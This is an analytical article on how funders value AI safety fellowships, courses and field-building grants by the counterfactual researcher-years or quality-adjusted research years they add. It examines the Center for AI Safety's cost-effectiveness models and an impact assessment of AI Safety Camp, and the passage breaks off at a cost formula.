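# Valuing AI safety training and field-building grants by the researcher-years they add

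## Talent grants and the unit they are valued in

AI safety is a small field of research aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the field had a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Philanthropists who want it to grow can pay researchers directly, or they can make talent grants, which fund fellowships, courses, student groups, workshops and similar projects meant to bring people into AI safety work or prepare them for it. Funders also call this field-building or capacity-building.

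One way to value a talent grant is to estimate how many years of research exist because of it and divide by its cost. The unit is the counterfactual researcher-year, a year of AI safety research that would not have happened without the grant. Such years are hard to estimate, mostly because a programme can count the alumni who do research but cannot observe what they would have done had they not attended.

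### The programmes

Introductory courses have the widest reach and cost the least. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that the organisation began with reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and that over 10,000 people have since taken its free online courses. Students read for two or three hours a week, then spend two hours in discussion with about eight peers and an expert facilitator. Most courses run over five weeks or five intensive days.

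A part-time project camp requires more of its participants. AI Safety Camp runs online for three months and puts participants into teams on projects the organisers have already selected. People with an idea and some research experience apply to lead a project, and project leads choose their own teams. The camp's *11th edition* had 27 public projects, each requiring ten hours a week. The sums are small. In its appeal for that edition, the camp said $40,000 would let it run 25 projects, and $300,000 would let it run 40 and pay stipends.

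MATS is the best-known mentored full-time fellowship. Its winter 2027 cohort runs for twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers their housing, meals and travel, and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. When raising money for the 2026 cohorts, Ryan Kidd, who directs the programme, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. This is slightly more than AI Safety Camp requested for 25 projects combined.

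Student groups reach people earliest in their careers. The Harvard AI Safety Team announced itself as a club to encourage Harvard undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety. Now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), it has around 95 members and a 24-hour office, and runs a weekend workshop each semester. Its counterpart, MIT AI Alignment, starts newcomers on an eight-week reading course that takes two hours a week.

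People often pass through several of these programmes. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, joined the Harvard group's reading course, met Redwood's chief executive at a retreat, and then did MATS at Redwood. Two programmes can each count him as an alumnus who went on to work in the field.

### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team, reported in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team gave away over $150M in 2025. That figure includes conferences, career advice and some work on risks other than AI, so the team spent less than the total on AI safety training. Individual grants have also become large. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university groups and runs a remote mentorship programme, announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had given it $50M for two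 years.

The Long-Term Future Fund was at the other end of the scale, backing individuals and very early projects. Its managers announced its closure in August 2026. According to EA Funds, the set of donation funds it belonged to, it had made more than 820 grants over nine years, worth just under $35M in total. Coefficient Giving's team gave more than that in an average quarter of 2025. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead wrote that other grantmakers now make many small AI safety grants, and that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. He added that many of the grants that most excited him also carried the most legal risk for the host charity. About $2.8M of the remaining money goes to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9M seeds a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

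The successor has a full-time manager, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000. Field-building is within its scope but may not receive most of the money. In its launch announcement, EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and too few organisations to employ them. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* notes that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which removes a second option for donors.

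### The multiplier argument

The usual case for paying for recruiters, when the same money could pay for research, is the multiplier argument. As Bergal puts it, a person can spend a little time on direct work, or spend that time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. The second choice almost doubles what the first person's career achieves.

In a hypothetical case, the recruiter and her friend each have 30-year careers, and she spends one year of hers persuading the friend to join the field. If she succeeds, the field gets 29 years of research from her and 30 from the friend, a total of 59 instead of 30. Since the attempt takes one year of her research time, it adds researcher-years on average as long as her chance of success is better than 1 in 30.

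Bergal says this depends on assumptions about the value of the work the recruiter gives up and about tractability, meaning how easily anyone can change what equally able people do with their careers. If the recruiter's own research is worth three times her friend's, the break-even chance rises from 1 in 30 to 1 in 10. If the friend was going to join anyway, recruiting him adds nothing. The argument also depends on the length of a career. If only the next five years of research matter, because AI systems then take over the work or the danger has passed, the recruiter has given up a fifth of her useful time and needs better than a 1 in 5 chance.

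Bergal's evidence on tractability is mainly a 2023 survey of what had influenced people's careers, along with testimonials that she admits to selecting herself. She has no rigorous method for assessing the work people give up to build capacity, only her judgement that many recent hires at the larger safety organisations would do more good building capacity. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her that he did not know how many of them would be capable of it. 80,000 Hours points out that direct work also recruits people. An academic who spends most of her time on research may still train dozens of students, and if she left research to become a recruiter, she would give up that training as well as her papers.

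### One alumna, three questions

Suppose a physics graduate named Ines spends three months on a research fellowship and two years later works on a team that studies the internal workings of neural networks. The fellowship's organizers would like to count her as one of its successes.

A graduate's public profile shows whether she works in AI safety. A programme's placement rate is the share of its alumni who work in the field at a later date, whatever the cause, and programmes advertise this number. MATS puts its own at about 80%. BlueDot Impact says on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and objected that BlueDot Impact gives no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. Better definitions would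 make placement rates more comparable, but they would not show whether the programmes caused the placements.

The fellowship's effect depends on what Ines would have done without it. If she would have gone into finance and stayed there, the fellowship produced a conversion, meaning that a participant entered AI safety who would otherwise never have done so. If she would have reached the same team a year later, it produced an acceleration, meaning that a participant entered the field, or became productive in it, sooner than otherwise. If she would have had the same job in the same month, the fellowship did not affect whether or when she got it.

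Real alumni describe the first two. Kaufman told Bergal that the Harvard group was probably "fairly counterfactual" for him. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Ariel Gil, whose standards organisation began as a project at AI Safety Camp, guesses that without the camp he would have started working full-time in the field at least a year later. Acceleration is the purpose of some programmes. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that MATS mainly aims to get talent into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so a low conversion rate would not by itself mean that MATS had failed.

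Ines may have displaced someone, meaning that she took a job, grant or mentor's time that a comparable person would otherwise have had. Her team had one opening. If the runner-up was just as good and went back to physics, the fellowship changed who does the research but not how much gets done. Displacement can also happen before the job, since Ines took a fellowship place and some hours of a mentor's week. Her work adds to the field's research if the runner-up found another safety job, or if the team would otherwise have left the post empty. 80,000 Hours thinks posts would commonly be left empty, because the gap between the best and second-best candidate is often wide and some organisations struggle to hire anyone.

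Thomas-Walters combines the last two questions into one test, under which a placement grows the field only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the role. The first condition is a little too strict, since a researcher who arrives a year early adds a year. Programmes neglect the second condition, and none of the 17 had published anything on it.

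The evidence in Kairos's retrospective gets weaker from one question to the next. Kairos used an AI agent to search for past participants in full-time AI safety roles, and staff checked each case by hand, finding around 80 people. Kairos concluded that its programmes were mostly responsible for "a large fraction" of these outcomes, based on surveys before and after each programme and the fact that many of the 80 had dealt with no other programme. It did not address who else might have filled those roles.

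### The formula

Put together, the three questions give a general formula for the value of a talent grant:

researcher-years per dollar = (*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *Y* × *q* × *d* − *D*) ÷ *C*

| Symbol | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of participants | The programme's records |
| *p*₁ | Chance that a participant goes on to do AI safety research | Follow-up of alumni, including those who ignore surveys |
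| *p*₀ | Chance that the same person would have done so without the programme | A comparison group, such as rejected applicants, or people's own estimates |
| *Y* | Years of research per entrant | Career histories and rates of leaving |
| *q* | Quality weight: the worth of this researcher's year against a standard researcher's | Research output, or ratings by senior researchers |
| *d* | Average discount for research that comes later | A view on when research will matter most |
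| *D* | Research lost through displacement, in the same weighted years | Employers' accounts of the runner-up and of what that person did next |
| *C* | Cost | Full accounts, with staff and mentors' time |

A hypothetical fellowship spends $2M on 50 people. Afterwards 60% of them do safety research, and 40% would have done so without the fellowship. Each entrant stays eight years at standard quality, and the discount factor for later work averages 0.6. The fellowship therefore adds 50 × 0.2 × 8 × 1 × 0.6, or 48 researcher-years. If displacement cancels a quarter of them, 36 remain, which is 18 per million dollars. Using the 60% placement rate instead of the 20-point difference, and ignoring displacement, would give 72 per million.

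The result is most sensitive to *p*₀. Raising it from 40% to 50%, with displacement still at a quarter, halves the value to 9 per million, and raising it to 55% lowers the value to 4.5. The formula subtracts *p*₀ from another sizeable probability, and only that other probability can be observed.

As written, it also treats each participant as either permanently in the field or out of it, so it misses acceleration. Comparing the two probabilities year by year and adding up the differences fixes this. In the invented fellowship, 20 people would have entered the field anyway. If each of them starts six months sooner and stops when they would have stopped, the fellowship adds ten researcher-years, which the discount barely reduces because they come at the start.

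Published estimates often use only part of this. According to 80,000 Hours, almost 1,000 of the 7,000-plus people who have come through BlueDot Impact now work full-time in AI safety. It argues that even if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join, that equals nearly 100 careers from a staff of seven. This estimate includes the number of participants and the change in probability, though the 10% is an assumption. It doesn't subtract for displacement, and it counts many roles outside research. Cost data are also scarce. Thomas-Walters found that only one of the 17 programmes published a full cost per outcome.

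### Why count researcher-years

Funders of AI safety want to lower the chance of catastrophe, and they would not need researcher-years as a proxy if they could measure that. The main obstacle, as Kidd said in reply to another reader of Thomas-Walters's audit, is that most of the benefit of this work is a reduction in existential risk, which no one can observe directly in the near term. He added that near-term proxies may mislead badly. People in the field disagree even about whether well-known research is good or bad for safety. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

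Researcher-years at least become visible within a few years of a grant. They also let a funder compare a reading group or a residential fellowship with the simplest alternative, paying a researcher's salary. If a year of a researcher's time costs $200,000 in total, and that person would otherwise have worked on something else, $1 million buys five researcher-years now. The hypothetical fellowship does much better than that if it adds 18 researcher-years per million dollars, but slightly worse if it adds 4.5. For finer comparisons, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, uses its own unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which includes weights for quality and timing.

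Counting researcher-years leaves out people who do something other than research. Rachel Weinberg, one of the people Bergal interviewed, took a semester off to study AI safety, decided against research, and later founded The Curve, a conference that brings together opposing camps in AI. Her work adds no researcher-years to the total. This omission matters more if, as Kairos argues, the field now has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers.

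Counting years also lets a funder separate what caused a career from how valuable that career is. BlueDot Impact lists OpenAI among the places where its alumni work on critical challenges. AI Safety Camp, whose alumni have also gone there, considers jobs at OpenAI net negative. The two could agree on how many years at OpenAI a course had caused and still disagree about whether to count those years as a benefit or a harm.

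## The quality-adjusted research year

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety released cost-effectiveness models of seven field-building programmes, along with the code. They are the most explicit published attempt to put talent grants on a common scale. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four programmes for undergraduates and high school students, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers three for people who already work in machine learning. Both measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

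QARYs are weighted so heavily that, in these models, one very able scientist produces 84 of them in a single calendar year. A programme can also add QARYs without adding a researcher, by moving someone who already does research onto a topic that the Center considers more relevant to safety. So 100 QARYs per million dollars can't be compared directly with 18 researcher-years per million dollars.

### The definition

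One quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is a year of research, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning research community. The scientist is at the peak of her productivity, does the work now, and stays in the AI profession. Her topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

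Anyone who differs from the baseline researcher counts for more or less than she does. The modellers set the rate by asking what they would trade. If they would give up ten hours of an engineer's work for one hour from an otherwise similar scientist, an engineer's hour is worth 0.1 of a scientist's hour. Their role weights, which they call scientist-equivalence, are 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer and 0.1 for a PhD student, so one professor is worth a hundred engineers of the same ability working on the same topic.

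Ability and topic work the same way. The modellers value an hour from a researcher with an ability of 2 as much as two hours from an average researcher. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, has a relevance of 10. A topic that the Center thinks has little to do with AI safety has a relevance of 0, so work on it produces no QARYs.

To value one participant, the modellers multiply these weights together at each moment and add up the product over 60 years:

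QARYs per participant = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *m*(*t*) × *v*(*t*) × *k*(*t*) d*t*

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | Scientist-equivalence: the role weight, averaged over the roles the participant might end up in |
| *a* | Research ability, relative to the machine learning research community |
| *h*(*t*) | Research labour at time *t*, as a share of a full research year |
| *r*(*t*) | Relevance of the topic, relative to adversarial robustness |
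| *m*(*t*) | Productivity, relative to the participant's own peak |
| *v*(*t*) | Time discount: the value of research at time *t* relative to research now |
| *k*(*t*) | Probability that the participant still works in AI |

The benefit of a programme is each participant's expected total QARYs with it minus their expected total without it, summed over participants. Dividing by the cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1M. The subtraction corresponds to *p*₁ − *p*₀ in the general formula, and *v* corresponds to the discount *d*. The integral has no term for displacement, so a participant's years in a research post count in full.

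The modellers discount future research by 20% a year, mainly because they think early researchers do most to shape a young subfield, so a research year that starts eight years from now is worth about 0.17 of one that starts today. A standard scientist who began now and worked for 60 years would produce only about 4.5 QARYs, most of them in her first five years.

### A simple example

The modellers begin with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years and then has 58 years until retirement. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so *s* is 0.02. They assume that ability is average, productivity is always at its peak, and nobody leaves AI, and they apply no discount. With the programme, the students who become scientists work on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1, instead of something with a relevance of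 0.

Each student is worth 0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and 0.02 × 0 × 58 = 0 without it. Ten students therefore add 11.6 QARYs, and dividing by $0.2M gives 58 QARYs per $1M.

The chance of becoming a scientist is 2% in both cases, so the whole benefit comes from the change of topic, and a count of research scientists would show no effect. The example also leaves out discounting. At a discount rate of 20% a year, those 58 years are worth about 2.9 years of research today, and the result falls from 58 to 2.9 per $1M.

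### Building up to a real programme

The modellers then add one group of factors at a time. Two of the four student programmes differ widely in cost. The Atlas Fellowship gave selected high school students a scholarship and a ten-day in-person programme, while the ML Safety Student Scholarship paid stipends to undergraduates who had an opportunity to do machine learning safety research. The third, MLSS, was a summer course for undergraduates that the Center has since replaced. The fourth, the student group, is a composite modelled on expensive, intensive groups at top universities such as Harvard. The professional programmes are a prize contest called the Trojan Detection Challenge, and a workshop and a social at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

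Each column below adds its factors to those in the column before, and the figures are QARYs per $1M.

| Programme | Cost and number of participants | Career odds and role weights | Ability and topic | Productivity, leaving AI and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
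| Trojan Detection Challenge | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

Of the student programmes, the undergraduate stipends have the estimate that changes most, so they best show the effect of each step. The first column changes only the budget and the number of students from the simple example. The budget is $50,000, of which $1,900 is fixed, and the benefit is 28 QARYs. At 1.16 QARYs per student, that implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each. The invented programme spent $20,000 per student, and this difference in cost accounts for the whole rise from 58 to 560 QARYs per $1 million.

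The second column replaces the flat 2% with a series of hurdles. A student has to pursue technical safety seriously, for example by getting a research internship, then get into a top PhD programme or skip the PhD, then find a post at a strong research institution. The modellers estimate the odds with and without the stipend and combine them with the role weights. They value a PhD student at 0.1 during the degree and expect her to be worth about 0.67 on average afterwards. The chance of becoming a professor could account for much of that 0.67, because a professor counts for 10 and so even a 4% chance would contribute 0.4. For the stipends, this method raises the score to 2,600, which the modellers attribute to the difference between participants' expected role weights with and without the programme.

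Adjusting for ability and topic then raises the score sevenfold, to 18,000. Stipend students have an ability of about 1, so nearly all of the rise comes from the topics they go on to study. Every programme's score rises at this step because the modellers think participants will move towards topics much more relevant than adversarial robustness. The estimates allow for some participants drifting away again after their PhDs.

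The last step divides the score by about 50, leaving 340. Discounting alone would divide it by 20 if the students started research two years from now. The reduction is larger because many of them spend the least discounted years as PhD students, when they are well below their peak and count for a tenth of a scientist, and because some leave AI. The final benefit is 17 QARYs, or about 0.7 per student.

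This last cut is larger for younger participants. It is about 70-fold for Atlas, whose students are still at school; about 20-fold for the student group, which includes people already doing PhDs; and about 14-fold for the professional programmes.

### The results

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
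| Cheaper NeurIPS workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: scientist funded for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: PhD student funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
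| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The highest score is about 6,000 times the lowest. The two baselines represent paying researchers directly. In each, the money moves a researcher with ten times average ability from a topic of relevance 0 to trojans, which have relevance 10, and the benefit ends when the funding does. A million dollars buys two calendar years of the scientist's time, which come to 170 QARYs after weighting.

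Atlas comes last mostly because it cost so much per student. Its first-stage benefit of 130 QARYs implies about 110 students, at about $80,000 each. Atlas also had wider aims than AI safety, and the models don't count any benefits from those. MLSS cost much less per student but did little to change what its students would go on to study. The student group reaches many people for its budget, and the modellers count only those who are new to the group that year, about a third of everyone it would meaningfully reach.

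These are average returns, but a funder deciding whether to add to a budget needs the return on the next dollar. The hypothetical cheaper workshop, which is the real one with $75,000 less prize money, allows a rough estimate. It produces 250 QARYs instead of 360, so the last $75,000 bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1M, less than half the real workshop's average.

### Why a conference social came first

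Dividing each stage of the social's calculation by the previous one gives the factors behind its score. About 300 people attend, and each counts as about 2.2 scientists on average because many are professors. The event raises the relevance of their later research by about 0.05 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. After discounting and the other adjustments, the rest of a career counts as about 4.3 years. Multiplying these factors gives about 140 QARYs, close to the published 150, for an event that cost $5,200.

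The professionals post attributes the gap between these programmes and direct funding mainly to cost per participant. This cost is about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, compared with $250,000 or $500,000 for a funded researcher. The funded researcher changes topic about 100 times as much as an attendee and has ten times the ability, but costs tens of thousands of times more. The attendees' smaller change in topic also lasts for the rest of their careers.

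The result depends on a very small effect that lasts for decades. The modellers counted anyone they thought had stayed longer than five minutes as an attendee, and 150 QARYs over 300 attendees is half a QARY each, the equivalent of six extra months of full-time work on adversarial robustness. A few people changing fields could produce that average, and so could a slight change in everyone, but either would be hard to detect by following attendees afterwards. The result also depends on the role weights. If a professor counted the same as a scientist, the average attendee's weight would be at most 1 instead of 2.2, and the score would fall by more than half.

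A funder could not spend a million dollars on NeurIPS socials at this rate, because that would take more than 190 events and NeurIPS is held only once a year. The modellers think socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes, and they suggest that a funder with a large budget run several kinds of programme.

### Where the inputs came from

The modellers took their default values from surveys of practitioners and from the judgement of the Center's staff. They describe most of the assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". They then adjusted the values for consistency and to reconcile the staff's beliefs with those of outside practitioners. In some cases they redefined a parameter after practitioners had given a number for it.

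Atlas had the least reliable inputs. Its key organisers were too busy to discuss them, so the modellers tended to make optimistic assumptions where they were very unsure. For example, they assumed much better prospects for Atlas students who skip a PhD than for students of the other programmes. Atlas still came last, so its low rank is somewhat more credible than its exact score.

To estimate topic relevance, practitioners guessed which topics participants worked on before and after a programme, and the Center's staff decided how relevant each topic was. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the modellers assumed that scientists, professors and PhD students had an even chance of already working on relevant trojans research (scored 10) or on something a tenth as relevant as adversarial robustness (scored 0.1), which gives an average of 5.05. They then assumed that the contest moved 2% of these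 people's research to trojans, raising the average to 5.15, and that engineers did not change topic.

The contest's lasting effect is that rise of 0.1. It would have been half as large if the practitioners had guessed 1% instead of 2%, and a couple of hundred entrants are too few to show which figure is right. The modellers themselves call relying on such guesses "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They recommend comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. None of the published results uses such a comparison, so every row of the table relies on someone's opinion of how much difference the programme makes.

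### Robustness tests

When the modellers varied the inputs, topic relevance changed the results most. In the test for student programmes, everyone starts on a topic of relevance 0, and some fraction moves to a topic of relevance 100 when the programme ends. The benefit is proportional to that fraction and to the relevance of the new topic, so a 10% chance of moving to a topic of relevance 100 is equivalent to a 1% chance of moving to one of relevance 1,000. Since people disagree about relevance by orders of magnitude, the modellers concluded that two plausible views of a programme's impact could differ by three orders of magnitude. A thousandfold range centred on the stipends' 340 would run from about 11 to about 11,000.

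Raising or lowering every topic's rating equally would not change the ranking of programmes. But programmes steer people towards different topics, so the relative ratings can matter a lot, as the results table shows. The hypothetical power aversion prize is the Trojan Detection Challenge with $15,000 less prize money and a topic rated at 100 instead of 10. It scores 9,900, while the real contest scores 390. Most of that gap comes from the Center's opinion that one topic is ten times as important as the other. A funder who disagreed would have no reason to prefer the power aversion prize to the Trojan Detection Challenge.

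The discount rate strongly affects every score but has less effect on the order of the student programmes, which mostly produce researchers at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high discount rates, because some of its members are already doing PhDs, and joint last at very low ones. Comparisons between student and professional programmes are more sensitive to the rate, since conference attendees are doing research now and undergraduates will do most of theirs years later.

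The modellers also tested four sets of inputs they considered less contentious. They widened and narrowed the gap in role weights between scientists and others by a factor of about 3.2, and raised and lowered fixed non-labour costs by the same factor. They changed fixed working hours by a factor of about 1.8 and wages by about 1.3. They also changed graduates' chances of getting a research post by a factor of about 1.3. For the student programmes, only the change in role weights moved any score by a factor of three or more, and only for the student group. The modellers called the results "surprisingly stable".

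That stability comes mostly from how they built the model and how far they moved the inputs. The model mostly multiplies its inputs together, so changing one by 30% usually can't change the result by much more than 30%. They also varied job prospects by a factor of only 1.3, which is a narrow range for an input they had guessed. The results were less stable for the professional programmes, especially the social. Half of the social's $5,200 goes on fixed costs, so a large enough rise in labour costs leaves no money for attendees.

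### Objections from readers

Several forum commenters questioned the models, most often about their evidence. One asked what the role weights were based on, how the modellers had arrived at their ability figures, and which inputs came from the Center's own views and which from data such as feedback surveys. No one has replied to that comment. Elsewhere, someone defending the model argued that a tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students fits how hard it is to become a scientist, and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. But part of the citation gap exists because scientists have had longer to collect them. The argument also doesn't support the weight of 10 for professors, on which the social's score depends.

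Another commenter could not see how one year of a scientist's time could be worth 84 years of research. One of the modellers explained that the scientist has ten times average ability and works on a topic with ten times the standard relevance, which gives 100. Discounting within the year reduces this by a little over a tenth, and slightly below-peak productivity accounts for the rest of the drop to 84. For the PhD student, the modeller gave a rough calculation of 100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (role) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (discounting) = 12.5. The modeller said that correcting the rough numbers brings this down to 8.4, while the published table has 8.7.

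The reply explains the arithmetic, but it also shows how much the comparison with direct funding depends on one assumption, that the funded scientist has an ability of 10 while students in the stipend programme have an ability of about 1. With a scientist of average ability, the baseline would fall from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1M. The stipends would then be 20 times as cost-effective as direct funding instead of twice, and even MLSS would be slightly more cost-effective than direct funding. There is some reason to treat the two groups differently, because a funder can read a scientist's publications but has little evidence of a student's ability. The modellers say in the student post that ability might reasonably vary by several orders of magnitude once publication records exist, but that they would be much less confident about this beforehand. This is a weaker justification for also giving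 the baseline PhD student an ability of 10.

A later commenter reported not finding this tenfold ability in the code. The commenter said that every ability variable in the parameter files was set to one, and that the program also printed an average ability of one. Nobody replied. If the claim is right, the published baselines cannot have come from those settings alone, because a scientist with an ability of one would produce about 8.4 QARYs instead of 84. The factor of ten may enter somewhere else in the code, or the code may have changed after publication. Most student results would barely change either way, since the stated averages for undergraduates and high school students run from 0.9 to 1.1. The PhD students in the student group have a stated average of 1.5, so the result for that programme could change more.

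The longest dispute was over the effects of the conference events. One commenter traced the social's effect to a line of code that amounts to 103 people each gaining 0.2 in relevance, spread over 400 attendees. But the model's settings give an average attendance of about 312. The commenter asked where the 103 came from, and said it still seemed surprising that a social could produce half a QARY per attendee.

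Another person asked how the modellers had estimated how many people the social and the workshop had won over. A modeller answered that practitioners with direct experience of the events had said what topics they believed participants worked on before and after. The modeller agreed that this was far from perfect and said that future work should survey the participants themselves, but argued that the ranking of the programmes did not depend much on these guesses. The assumed changes in relevance differed only about twofold between programmes, while cost per participant differed about 20-fold and average role weight about sevenfold.

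The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that the ranking would change if workshops won over 100 times as many people as socials, or the reverse. The assumed effects differ by only a factor of two because practitioners guessed similar numbers, which is weak evidence that the true effects are similar. The commenter allowed that the model could help people turn their own intuitions into decisions, but thought everyone else could learn little from it beyond what those intuitions were.

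### Later use

The modellers invited people with other views to publish their own quantitative models. It is unclear how far the Center itself relied on the results, and a commenter who asked whether they had changed its programmes got no answer. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) linked to the student post in April 2024, when it was looking for a co-founder for a new organisation to support AI safety groups, but did not quote any of the figures.

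In a discussion of AI Safety Camp, Sam Holton assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 to produce and then does ten years of quality-adjusted, time-discounted research. That makes 333 QARYs per $1M, which Holton thought similar to the Center's estimate for MLSS. However, the final estimate for MLSS is 19, and 333 is close to the estimate of 340 for undergraduate stipends. Ten QARYs per researcher is also high by the Center's rules. At a 20% discount, a standard scientist produces about 4.5 QARYs over a career, so a new researcher would need more than twice the standard ability or a topic more than twice as relevant as adversarial robustness to reach ten.

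## Estimating who would have entered the field anyway

To estimate its effect from its placement rate, a programme also has to estimate *p*₀, the chance that its participants would have gone into AI safety research anyway. It can do this directly by following similar people who did not take part, but none of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit has published such a comparison. Programmes rely instead on what alumni had done before they enrolled, what they said they planned to do, or how much credit they give the programme afterwards. These methods can give very different estimates for the same programme.

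### Four rates for AI Safety Camp

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to count the participants whom the camp had converted into AI safety researchers. They surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about a tenth of the 249 people they counted. They also searched through the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online and were old enough for results to show.

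The placement rate alone would have looked impressive. Of the 24 people who replied, 17 (71%) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it. Of the 101 people, about two-thirds had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and nearly half had a publication.

To estimate the counterfactual, Holton and Yagudin first looked for people with no AI publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. They found 21 of the 101, or 20.8%. They then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, because they thought such people were probably already entering the field. This left eight, or 7.9%. They gave Fabien Roger, by then at Redwood Research, as a typical member of this group.

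Four of the survey's 24 respondents (16.7%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%.

| Rate | Count | Who counts as a new researcher | What has to be true for the rate to be right |
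|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | 21 of 101 | Anyone whose first AI publication came after the camp | None of them would have published without it |
| 16.7% | 4 of 24 | Anyone who calls the camp pivotal | Respondents are typical, and judge their own past correctly |
| 7.9% | 8 of 101 | Anyone with a first publication after the camp and no earlier research experience | All eight needed the camp, and nobody with research experience did |
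| 1.6% | 4 of 249 | Anyone who calls the camp pivotal | The camp converted none of the people who did not reply |

Holton thought 7.9% was the most reasonable of these figures, because surveys tend to attract people with very good or very bad experiences. He settled on 5–10% for a camp run in the same way, and gave himself a 70% chance of being right.

The choice is sensible, since the survey rates are hard to defend. The 1.6% rate implies four converts in the whole history of the camp, while the career search found eight plausible ones in three camps. The 16.7% rate is based on so few people that a single answer changes it by four percentage points. The number of "pivotal" respondents is also uncertain, because the assessment gives four in its main estimate and five in its description of typical researchers. With five, the rates become 2.0% and 20.8%.

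But 7.9% could be too high or too low. Some of the eight may have been about to enter the field when they applied, and having no earlier research doesn't rule that out. The filter also removes people with a machine learning background whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety, which would make the figure too low. Publication is an imprecise test as well, since one paper on AI was enough to count, while someone who took a safety job and published nothing did not count.

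The range of 5–10% is probably too narrow as well. If the 101 people are a random sample of camp participants, chance variation alone gives a 70% interval of roughly 5% to 11%. Holton's range therefore allows for little beyond chance variation, even though there is more uncertainty about whether the eight would have entered the field without the camp.

### Who did the assessment, and of which camps

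The camp's organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 for the assessment. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp and have friends in its community, and Yagudin is a co-author of the assessment. Holton investigated independently, though the directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. The assessment discloses all of this except the fee, which an organiser gave when a reader asked.

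Leech, a director of the firm that wrote the assessment, is also one of the four or five respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment names him as representative of that group. If he is one of the four, leaving him out gives three of 23, or 13%. Including him has no obvious effect on the 7.9%, which came from the career search. Holton says the result surprised him because he had expected to find that virtually all participants were heading into AI safety anyway.

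Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that the camps had differed so much in format, structure, leadership and participants that it made little sense to evaluate them as one thing. Holton replied that he shared the worry and therefore put more trust in the three online camps. This answers Kulveit's objection for the 7.9%, but not for the survey rates, which pool every camp. It also leaves open whether the 7.9% applies to any other year. Leech agreed that the estimate probably doesn't generalise. The camp had mainly given him encouragement and the confidence to go ahead, and he imagined that this works 20 times better in person.

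### From a conversion rate to a cost

The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and divided:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

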